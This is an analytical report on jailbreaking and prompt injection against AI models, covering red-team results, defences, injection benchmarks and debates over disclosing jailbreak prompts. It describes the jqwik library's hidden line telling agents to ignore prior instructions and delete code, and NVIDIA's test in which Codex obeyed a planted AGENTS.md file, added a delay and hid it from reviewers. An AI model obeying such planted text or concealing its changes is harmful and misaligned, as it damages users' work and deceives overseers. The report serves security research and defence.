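FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5, yet AISI found jailbreaks for all three model generations. The results differ partly because Timm and colleagues used fixed prompts and deliberately left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's behaviour. Such methods cost more to run but can work better against strong defences. A skilled human also learns from each refusal. The $14,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a determined expert would need to spend, since six hours of a small team's time may well cost less.

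Timing probably contributed as well. AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April, and OpenAI updated the safeguards before FAR.AI tested it around the end of June. AISI attacked GPT-5.6 before launch, while FAR.AI tested the released version. Some of the jailbreaks AISI found may have stopped working by the time FAR.AI ran its tests.

Results also depend on the type of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Anthropic's January figures cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 covers cyberattacks. Cyber requests are probably harder to block because security professionals make so many legitimate ones.

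The hours are not comparable either. Anthropic's 1,736 hours are the total time everyone spent attacking the system, including failed attempts, while AISI's six hours are the time until a success. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's test is the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk flaw, although that attack did not meet the standard for a universal jailbreak.

Whether testers use a chat or an agent also matters, but studies disagree about which is easier to jailbreak. AISI needed days to jailbreak Fable 5 as an agent but only hours in single exchanges, whereas the models in the Copilot study complied with forbidden requests only in the longer agentic task. AISI had to keep an agent working on a forbidden task despite unusually strict safeguards, while Kumar and Maple only needed the agent to write forbidden text and used models that probably had weaker protection. FAR.AI's results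 add little here because its researchers gave the models no tools and sent every attack through a chat interface.

Testers also differ in whether they check the quality of what they extract. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other. Timm and colleagues did not measure whether the forbidden answers were correct, but they cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. Penligent reports that the jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6 also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

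Some safeguards have clearly become harder to break. For certain types of request, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies reports an increase from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, about the same ratio and possibly the same comparison.

But better models don't automatically have better safeguards. Davies found that capability benchmark scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and he credits engineering investment for the gains. FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of Grok fits this view. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

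The evidence on Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, comes from its developer, Anthropic, which writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". That doesn't rule out less severe ones. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, tested alongside it, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. A company's tests of its own models carry less weight than an outside attempt to break them would.

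### Defences and their costs

Kumar and Maple recommend that developers monitor whole sessions as well as individual messages, because the signs of misuse may be spread across a session. They also recommend inspecting the files an agent writes, and treating it as a warning sign when a user justifies sensitive content by saying it will improve a test score. They don't consider any of these defences complete.

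**Checking whole trajectories** lets a monitor connect steps that each look harmless alone. OpenAI already uses automated systems to search for unsafe patterns across conversations. It reasons that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so a safeguard may still prevent the harm after an attacker has completed one of them. But such monitoring often comes late, and an attacker can split a project among several accounts. Linking their records requires the developer to store more customer data, which it can't do for customers who have chosen zero data retention.

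Broader checks also need more computing power. When Cunningham and colleagues judged each output together with its input, their safeguards used about 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers. They later reduced this to 3.5% of what the older system used by running a lightweight probe on all traffic and sending only the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. This may not work as well for agents. Their probe experiments cut off conversations at 20,000 tokens, or very roughly 15,000 words, and a coding session with hundreds of tool calls can be much longer.

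False alarms are another drawback, and they add up over a long session. Anthropic's newest classifier system flagged 0.05% of queries in ordinary traffic. If a developer applied a similar check to each of 200 steps in a coding session, and the errors were independent, about one harmless session in ten would be blocked at least once. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so security researchers would encounter them often and most programmers rarely would. A monitor that judges the whole session once could avoid some of these interruptions, but it would act later.

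**Inspecting written files** matters because an agent's chat reply may be harmless when the file it has just saved is not. The check has to run on the developer's side, because an attacker could switch off a scanner on his own computer. Timm and colleagues also recommend that developers monitor the model's reasoning, its plans for using tools and its internal activations, which may show that it is about to comply even when the user has told it to disguise the output. Activation checks need careful calibration, because the probe that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

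File inspection is most likely to hurt people who handle dangerous material for good reasons. A malware researcher may need to save samples, and a safety tester may need a file full of harmful prompts. Such people already trigger safeguards, as the OALABS researchers did. Kumar and Maple consider catching the pattern they found without obstructing such work an open problem.

Developers have so far accepted that their safeguards will obstruct a good deal of legitimate use. CNAS writes that developers often have to overcorrect and block harmless requests to protect models against the strongest attacks. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and admits that they can get in the way of legitimate users. It lets those users keep working by retrying a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

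**Verifying users**, the basis of access controls, is the only one of these defences that deals directly with authority. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for "trusted defenders" and offers the rest of the model to the public. This lets professionals do dual-use work, which can serve both attack and defence.

But somebody has to vet the applicants, who must hand over personal or company information. Students and independent researchers may find it hard to qualify even when their work is legitimate. Vetting also makes a stolen account more dangerous, because the thief gains capabilities that the public doesn't have. The model may then offer little further protection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong, identifies a relative weakness in the successor to the model that Anthropic released to trusted partners: Mythos 5.1 accepts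 claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

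## Instructions hidden in the material an agent reads

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in material that an agent reads, such as a file or a test result. If a coding agent follows the instruction, the outsider is directing a program that has the user's permissions. Vetting users doesn't help, because the user may be honest and the outsider doesn't need an account with the model's developer.

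### One stream of text

The harness adds every tool result to the prompt, so the model receives the user's request, the developer's standing rules and the contents of a stranger's web page as one sequence of text. The harness can label each part with its origin, and developers train models to give a user's words more weight than a tool's output. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will respect these labels, and nothing else enforces them.

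An agent also can't ignore every instruction in third-party text, since following such instructions is much of its job. A useful agent usually follows the build instructions in a README file, for example, or runs a command that an error message recommends.

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured where this process goes wrong by putting a unique marker in the injected text and tracking it through four stages: the agent reads the text, stores it, passes it on and acts on it. In 950 runs with five leading models, the text reached the model every time, as expected, because an agent can't judge a document before reading it. All the differences in safety between the models arose at later stages.

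Coding agents read material from many places that outsiders can write to:

- **Repositories** contain comments, documentation and bug reports. On a public project, anyone can file a bug report.
- **Dependencies** are the outside libraries that a project uses. Each one brings its own code, documentation and printed output, and most programmers never read most of it.
- **Logs** often record what strangers typed, such as a name in a web form. An attacker can therefore plant text in a log without breaking into anything.
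- **Project instruction files** tell an agent how to work on a particular project. They are the most direct way in, because the agent treats their contents as guidance by design.

In an injection, someone other than the agent's user writes instructions the agent reads. In the GTG-2002 case, by contrast, the extortionist used an instruction file to give his own agent a cover story.

### The jqwik library

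The best-known recent case began as a protest by Johannes Link, who opposes generative AI and develops jqwik, a library for testing Java programs. In version 1.10.0, released on May 25, 2026, Link added a command for any AI agent to disregard its earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. It was printed as an extra line whenever someone ran their tests.

People watching the tests in a terminal saw nothing unusual because the library followed the line with control codes that erased it from the screen, as *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains. These codes work only where a terminal displays the text, so the full line remained in captured output, such as a build log or the result that a harness passes to an agent.

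A Java developer, Ramon Batllet, found the instruction two days later, after an automated tool had proposed the new version for a project. He compared the compiled library with the published source code and then complained publicly on GitHub. According to Jacobs, in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, Batllet objected that the instruction was as destructive as possible, gave no warning, and would harm the person whose work the agent deleted. He did not object to Link's resistance to AI.

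Anthropic's Claude recognised the instruction and ignored it. According to the headline of Jacobs' article, the trick "almost worked", but Jacobs mentions no agent that obeyed. Batllet worried that a less robust agent might have obeyed.

In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), Link says he wanted to irritate people who used his library with agents, and that he erased the line from the terminal because he didn't want to look at it himself. He denies hiding the change. The code was in the public repository from May 23, he announced it on Mastodon, and the release notes and user guide warned that the project was not meant for coding agents. Jacobs reports that Link explained the line in the documentation only after Batllet's discovery. Both accounts could be true, since the warning Link quotes discourages the use of agents but doesn't mention an order to delete anything. A notice in a repository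 also does little to warn people whose software updates automatically.

A testing library runs code on the user's machine, so Link could have deleted the files directly. But security tools look for programs that delete files, and they are much less likely to flag a printed English sentence. The injection left the deletion to an agent the user already trusted.

### NVIDIA's attack on Codex

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by its AI Red Team, which used a small practice project that depended on a malicious library the team had written. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it wrote its own version of AGENTS.md, the instruction file that Codex reads for a project's conventions.

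The user had asked Codex only to change a greeting, but Codex followed instructions in the planted file and added a five-minute delay to the program, a fairly harmless stand-in for something worse. The file also contained an instruction to leave the delay out of the description of the change. Codex added a comment asking other AI tools not to mention the delay, in case a reviewer relied on one for a summary. The team had switched off the agent's internet access, but this did not prevent the attack because the library was already inside the environment.

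According to the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised dependency. The argument is limited but sound, since NVIDIA itself says that the attacker must already be able to run code in the user's environment, and someone who can do that can cause plenty of damage without an agent.

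The agent still adds to what an attacker can do. A library used only for testing normally doesn't reach the finished product, but a change the agent makes to the project's own code does, and it remains after the programmer removes the library. The change also comes with a plausible description, as part of work the programmer requested, so a hurried reviewer may well approve it.

OpenAI's reply also applies only to attacks that begin with malicious code, such as a compromised dependency. An outsider who plants an instruction in a bug report or a web page can't run anything on the user's machine unless the agent follows that instruction.

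### How often injections succeed

By mid-2026 the large developers were publishing some results on prompt injection, but buyers could hardly compare them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares what four developers published. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with an outside benchmark and its own set of 129 browser environments. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to other services. Google split its safety evidence between two kinds of document, and Meta had no such document for a closed model.

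The security company Gray Swan runs the same tests on models from different developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers injection and other hazards, such as cheating on tasks and helping with chemical weapons. In December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests in which participants try to break models without knowing which ones they are. It has held 19 of these contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

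One of these contests dealt specifically with injection. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time, and succeeded against every model at least once. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attacks did not count if the agent misbehaved but did not hide it, so the rate of misbehaviour alone was probably higher.

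The tracker's measure is the probability that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. These are the figures that news sites reported for the best and worst models:

| Model | Developer | Chance of compromise within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | 2.5% |
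| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

The news site iAfrica also reports that Anthropic's models came close behind Google's and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. The figure for Kimi comes from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

Such figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attack had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attacks would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 94.3% success rate within 15 attacks would then correspond to about 17% for a single attack, and 2.3% to less than 0.2%.

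Real attacks aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, published in November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, at least one of ten succeeded in 33.6%, and at least one of 100 in 63%. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for 100. Apparently almost every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds quickly, so extra attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts. They still help a great deal, and an attacker can make them with little extra effort by posting the same text on hundreds of web pages.

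Newer models do much better on these tests. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers compromised Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 5.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The tracker uses a later version of Gray Swan's injection benchmark, so the Opus 5 figure doesn't show that Opus 5 matches Gemini 4 Argon.

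Low scores on a fixed set of attacks have another weakness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, warns that evaluations must adapt because a system that stops known attacks may still fall to new ones. Attacks written by someone who has studied one model could work better against it than attacks collected in earlier contests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's score of 2.5% for the same model contradicts that claim, because it means some of Gray Swan's attacks also succeeded. But if PromptArmor's attacks work, Carbon is less secure in some settings than its Gray Swan score suggests.

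Gray Swan is more independent than a developer testing its own model, but it works closely with developers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), the research paper on the injection contest. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which brought the tracker's total to 17. The news reports don't make clear whether the injection benchmark is one of the 12. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's model came last on injection, which gives that claim some support.

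### Why researchers publish injections in detail

NVIDIA printed the complete instruction file from its attack, and several websites reprinted the jqwik line word for word. A paper by Google researchers on their own product, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), has an appendix with examples of the text that triggered the attacks. But Kumar and Maple withheld the prompts from their Copilot study, and Anthropic's case studies of cyberattacks don't contain real prompts, mainly because a copycat could reuse them.

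One reason for the difference is that the potential victims of an injection can act on a warning. Batllet also reported the jqwik problem to the developers of Claude Code. According to *When the maintainer is the attacker*, he included a digital fingerprint of the affected file and a sample of its output. Programmers could use the fingerprint to check their own copy and go back to an older version. A company that criminals might attack with a jailbroken agent can't respond this way, because it can't change the agent they use.

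Private reporting would also have made little sense in the jqwik case. Coordinated disclosure gives a vendor time to fix a mistake, but Link had added the line on purpose.

The other reason is that part of the fix lies outside the model. NVIDIA recommends using exact versions of dependencies, so that a new release isn't installed unnoticed, and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes. Users can also give an agent fewer permissions or require approval for risky actions. These measures limit the damage however the attacker words the injection. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic added probes that check what the model reads and a classifier that reviews its actions, The Space Lab reports. The true rate could still be as high as about 2%, but the result shows how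 much a developer can gain without changing the model.

However, both reasons support publishing an injection's location and effect more strongly than publishing its exact words. Users of jqwik needed the version number and the fingerprint. The wording mainly helped sceptics confirm that Batllet was right. That was valuable, and publishing it did little harm because any attacker could have invented such a blunt command.

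Some attacks depend on wording that takes skill to find. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. NIST reports that CAISI found in the contest data that attacks that work on robust models often work on weaker ones too. An attack that transfers this way is almost as reusable as a universal jailbreak. Publishing it would endanger users of every model whose developer had not yet responded, and people who run a downloaded model themselves may never receive an update.

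Jailbreaks aren't always secret, either. The universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found cheaply on the weaker models combined publicly documented techniques, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), though a description of a technique isn't a working prompt.

Researchers sometimes publish a new jailbreak because private reporting has failed. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Adversa AI told xAI about a jailbreak in June 2026, tried twice in August to coordinate disclosure and received no answer. Adversa couldn't report the same attack to Google, whose vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks. It then published a report with advice for defenders. Such advice can help organisations that build on someone else's model. A school with a tutoring assistant, for example, can't retrain the model, but it can add a filter or switch to another supplier.

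## Why exact prompts are withheld and what is published instead

People who jailbreak AI models often disclose which models they broke and roughly how, but they rarely publish the exact prompt. Most say they withhold it to prevent misuse, though some critics suspect that secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment and lawsuits.

### A jailbreak that worked on many models

In August 2025, a researcher at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, was building software to help train monitors, which are programs that watch AI agents for misbehaviour. On September 9, the researcher wondered whether a criminal could repurpose a prompt from that software, and tested the idea that afternoon. Within two or three hours, the researcher had turned the prompt into a universal jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. It took about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading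 models of the time without being adjusted for each one.

The researcher began reporting the jailbreak privately that month to developers that had a channel for such reports. A public account followed in 2026, at least ten months later, with results for 23 models from seven providers. The test set had 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researcher named the broad techniques that the prompt combines, which other people had already published. The researcher left out the prompt's wording and how the techniques fit together. Developers and government AI institutes can ask for a fuller private report.

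The researcher admitted being unsure how much detail was safe to publish. Someone might reconstruct the attack from the description, and attackers could use even a list of vulnerable models to decide which ones to try. Meanwhile, a jailbreaker known as Pliny had independently developed and posted a similar prompt, which worked on GPT-5.2.

### Why researchers keep prompts back

A working prompt can help people who could not have written it themselves. Kumar and Maple feared that releasing theirs "could enable misuse". *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over long conversations, argues that exact templates could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". The general approach was already well known, so the author didn't notify any developer, but still withheld the exact wording.

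Jailbreaks seem easy to reuse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. The researchers could apply each one by putting a request into a fixed template, without needing another model to adapt it. Kumar and Maple's attack on coding agents took several exchanges, but they also followed a fixed script, which included their feedback to the agent, so another person could presumably have reused it.

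A prompt may also work on models from other companies. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does not publish the prompts used in its jailbreak tests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, consider publication especially risky when an attack transfers between models or works on open-weight ones, which no developer can patch centrally. In the 2026 tests, the MATS jailbreak, a single prompt, succeeded almost every time on all the DeepSeek models but never on Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6 or Haiku 4.5.

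Fixes are partial and reach some models much later than others. Timm and colleagues attribute the most robust safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. A developer with weak safeguards is therefore unlikely to catch up during an embargo of a few weeks. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which Davies reports are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

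When a weakness has no complete fix, that can be a reason both to warn people widely and to keep the working prompt private. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers at AISI, describes an attack on safety classifiers as "not a one-off vulnerability that can be patched", and concludes from this that defenders everywhere should know about it. The researchers withheld the attack prompts, the code and significant details of the method, and gave the two affected developers at least six weeks' notice.

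Small variants of a blocked prompt may still work, which would justify keeping the prompt secret even after a fix. This motive is mostly inferred. Maple and colleagues come closest to stating it when they oppose releasing details that enable "reproduction or adaptation" of an attack. Evidence from Timm and colleagues only partly supports the concern. They rewrote public jailbreaks for their tests because they expected developers to have blocked the widely circulated wording, but expected the underlying mechanism to still work. If they are right, the exact wording of a famous jailbreak soon becomes much less useful to an attacker, while the mechanism, which researchers are often willing to describe, remains useful.

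Organisations that test models have another reason to withhold prompts. If the test prompts are public, a developer can train its model to refuse them and get a better score without making the model much safer. Maple and colleagues give this reason alongside misuse. The research nonprofit Transluce may similarly withhold some of the attack prompts it has found, under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, so that it can later check whether a developer has fixed the broader problem or only blocked the examples it received.

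Finally, researchers can withhold a prompt and publish it later, but they can't take it back once it is public. Maple and colleagues therefore judged each decision to publish by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. For each type of content they asked, among other things, whether it had any lawful use and whether attackers mainly lacked information or materials. A prompt that extracts weapons instructions is less dangerous if the attacker's main obstacle is obtaining the ingredients.

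### Reputation and liability

Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that releasing a powerful jailbreak before a fix is dangerous, but they argue that the confidentiality terms of bug bounties protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so a confirmed universal jailbreak embarrasses them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers fear lawsuits. They see a sign of the industry's worry about liability in OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later retreated from that position. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's own records of a model's risks could later help victims prove negligence, which would give the developer a reason to leave a report unanswered.

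Both motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. OpenAI's testimony shows that the company cares about liability, but it doesn't show that liability is why it keeps any particular jailbreak secret. The legal argument also explains ignored reports better than withheld prompts. Kumar and Maple and the MATS researcher withheld their prompts too, though they have no product to defend. They may also have an interest in secrecy, since a claim that nobody can test is hard to refute. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without consent. That rule would make sense whether Anthropic feared that variants still worked or wanted to avoid bad publicity.

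The critics Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree with developers that full prompts and harmful outputs should stay confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed. The dispute is therefore mostly about other information, such as whether a jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how long the developer took to respond.

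### Objections to secrecy

One objection to withholding prompts is that attackers will find the method anyway. The AISI researchers think the main idea behind their attack is natural enough that "sophisticated attackers are likely already exploring similar approaches". Pliny's prompt shows that two people can independently come up with much the same jailbreak. Other jailbreaks are already public. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares jailbreaking with coercive control in abusive relationships, reproduces the text of a jailbreak whose creator had publicly taken credit for it. Its researchers reasoned that jailbreaking communities share such prompts freely, so reprinting one would help security researchers more than attackers. They also needed the text for their analysis.

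But rediscovery takes skill, and many attackers have little. The amateur who broke into 14 companies used a simple cover story and might never have come up with anything more elaborate. The MATS researcher needed only a few hours, but had an expert's knowledge and started from a prompt that needed little change. A single parallel discovery is also weak evidence of how often such discoveries happen.

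Another objection, which Kumar and Maple concede, is that outsiders can't fully replicate the claim. A detailed description of the method can partly make up for a missing prompt. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns research papers on jailbreaks into working attacks. For six attacks that were especially hard to reproduce, its first versions fell an average of 16.2 percentage points short of the published success rates, and refinement reduced the gap to 7.6 points. This helps replication, but an attacker could use the same papers in the same way.

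To test how much their paper revealed, the AISI researchers watched experienced engineers try to build the attack from the public text, and concluded that doing so against a real system would take substantial further research. Few other researchers report testing their redactions like this. The result would be more useful if the researchers had reported how long the engineers worked and how close they came to a working attack.

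Some researchers offer controlled access as a compromise. FAR.AI shares its unredacted report with government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, who must state their intended use. MLCommons keeps its prompts, model responses and scoring records for authorised auditors, and *ADVERSA* invites requests from researchers who want to replicate the work. Controlled access lets others check the claims, but the people making the claims choose who gets it. A student or a sceptical journalist would probably not qualify. At the time of its report, MLCommons could cite only a review of its attack code by one of its own member organisations.

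Secrecy can also leave other vendors exposed, since a jailbreak reported to one company may work on another's model. Researchers can reduce this risk by warning other developers privately, as FAR.AI did when it sent its unredacted report to leading developers before publication. But the MATS researcher could report only to companies with a suitable channel, and nobody can privately warn everyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model. Bounty terms may also leave it unclear whether a researcher can legally tell a second company.

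Without publicity, developers may feel less pressure to fix the problem. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with redacted evidence that a model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Public test results can create some pressure without revealing the prompt, and FAR.AI's leaderboard is partly meant to do this.

It is hard to tell whether private reports or publicity do more to make companies fix jailbreaks. The MATS researcher found Grok 4 among the easiest models to jailbreak in late 2025, while newer Grok models resisted the same prompt much better. xAI may have responded to a private report, although the researcher could not confirm this. It may also have responded to publicity, since Pliny's similar prompt was public by then, or improved its safeguards for unrelated reasons.

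Published prompts can also help defenders directly. JailbreakBench, a public test suite, keeps an open collection of attack prompts and the answers they produced. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that jailbreak researchers have hesitated to release them, but argues that developers can use them as a first set of training examples for better defences. Large developers can get examples from their own red-teamers and bounty programmes, so an open collection is probably most useful to academics and small companies. However, a model trained on it may learn to refuse the published examples and little else, which is the drawback that worries MLCommons.

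### A worked example

Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that works on models from two vendors and reports it privately to both. Vendor A fixes it in 5 days and vendor B in 60. On each vendor's models, half of all attempts to use the jailbreak succeed before the fix, and none succeed after it.

If the finder also publishes the prompt, attackers make 20 attempts a day against each vendor that hasn't fixed the vulnerability. If the finder stays silent, only people who have discovered the method themselves make attempts.

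| Scenario | Attempts per day at each unfixed vendor | Days until A and B fix it | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication, B no faster | 20 | 5 and 60 | 650 |
| Publication, B hurries | 20 | 5 and 10 | 150 |
| Silence, little rediscovery | 2 | 5 and 60 | 65 |
| Silence, much rediscovery | 10 | 5 and 60 | 325 |

Each total is half the daily attempts multiplied by the two vendors' combined days of exposure. For example, the first row is ½ × 20 × (5 + 60) = 650.

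The case for publication over silence gets stronger as more attackers rediscover the method and as publicity speeds up B's fix. Under silence, each rediscovered attempt per day adds 32.5 successes over the whole period. If publicity cuts B's time to 10 days, the two policies are equally harmful at about 4.6 rediscovered attempts a day. If publicity doesn't speed up the fix, silence is better with fewer than 20 rediscovered attempts a day. With 2 a day, publicity would have to cut B's time to a day and a half to break even.

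The finder could also give both vendors a deadline, after which the public will learn that the flaw exists. Suppose this makes B finish in 20 days while the prompt stays secret. The total falls to 25 successes with 2 rediscovered attempts a day and 125 with 10, both fewer than with immediate publication. The benefit comes from the pressure on B, which the finder can create without revealing the prompt.

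In the example, a fix ends the attack completely, which favors publication. If variants survive, a published prompt gives many more people a starting point. The example also counts all successes as equally harmful, although one set of instructions for a biological weapon could do more harm than hundreds of phishing emails. For an open-weight model, B's fix never reaches the copies already in circulation, so publicity can't do much to shorten their exposure.

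The rediscovery rate is also hard for a finder to estimate, because only the developer could search its stored sessions for earlier uses of a reported method. The developer therefore has the best evidence on whether secrecy is working, but critics accuse it of benefiting from that secrecy.

### Transluce's two categories

Transluce already sets a deadline of this kind for some flaws. Its policy, dated August 27, 2026, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the developer first and makes it public within 60 days. The two sides can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

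To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also be able to meaningfully help malicious people cause concrete harm soon, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. Ordinary software flaws usually qualify. Transluce also includes a small minority of weaknesses in models' safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and some that involve cyberattacks or biological weapons.

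Most other problems with a model's conduct are behavioural flaws, including flattery, manipulation, deception and harm to users' mental health. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one in time, and whether silence would make the public safer. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for example, a public warning is of little use to criminals and lets people choose a safer product.

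The requirement for a specific fix doesn't suit jailbreaks well. AISI says nobody can simply patch the weakness behind its attack on classifiers. Read strictly, the requirement would make that weakness a behavioural flaw, even though it can help people obtain dangerous information. Transluce would presumably still treat it as a security vulnerability, since the policy names universal jailbreaks as an example. But the 60-day period is less useful when the developer can reduce a weakness but not remove it.

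Transluce doesn't have to publish a prompt when the deadline passes, either. The policy has an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, and Transluce may give developers details that it keeps from the public. It may also skip the advance warning if a developer has a pattern of retaliating against researchers or offers them no legal protection. Under a 60-day rule, the MATS researcher could have gone public in November 2025, well before the account actually appeared, and still left out the prompt.

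### Degrees of disclosure

Researchers and developers have several options between silence and full publication. The least informative is to say only that a jailbreak exists. According to the programmer Willison's blog (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak behind the temporary shutdown of Claude Fable 5 "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Readers can't check whether it was narrow, or even whether it worked, and can at most watch what the developer and the authorities do next.

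A description of the type of attack gives outsiders something to test. Entries in 0DIN's public register explain in a few sentences how a jailbreak works and list its severity, the models it affects and its highest score. A skilled reader can build a version from this and try it. Success confirms that the type of attack is real, but failure could mean that the reader built it badly or that the developer has fixed the problem.

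Kumar and Maple went further and described the stages of their attack in order, but not the wording of the prompts. Their description was enough for Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code* to explain the attack to a general audience. An experienced tester could probably use it to build a similar attack, which makes the claim easier to check but also means that withholding the wording protects the public less than it might appear to.

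Test results show how large a problem is, and outsiders can sometimes check part of them. The MATS researcher sent each of the 179 requests to the models twice, once plainly and once inside the jailbreak. The plain requests come from a public test set, and the researcher listed the models' settings, so anyone with access to the same models can repeat the plain half of the experiment and see whether the figures are about right. This check is useful because some models answered a fair number of the requests without any jailbreak.

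Readers have to take the half of the results that used the jailbreak on trust, and that half includes some of the most striking ones. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of 29 cyber requests with its step-by-step reasoning off and 19 with it on. These figures come from a single run judged by another AI model. They are conservative because they count only answers that received a perfect score, though the judge can still be wrong.

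The researcher also ran ablations, which remove one part of the prompt at a time to measure how much it contributes. The public account identifies the six parts only by number. Without component 1, the success rate fell by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied 47% of the time. Removing component 6 made no difference. A reader learns that models fail for different reasons, so a defence that works for one may not protect another. But a developer without the private report can't tell which technique component 1 is, so can't use the finding to improve its safeguards.

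MLCommons publishes less about each model. It gives each one an overall grade and a resilience gap, but reports the results for each type of harm only as an average over all the models. The resilience gap, its main measure, is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share under attack. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The tests covered single chat messages, not agents.

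Maple and colleagues publish only those averages partly because of the danger, but also because, they say, their automated judge still makes too many errors and they can't yet give proper margins of error for individual models. They plan to publish more detail when they can. Child-safety experts told them that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. But they expect to keep publishing only the averages for weapons capable of mass harm.

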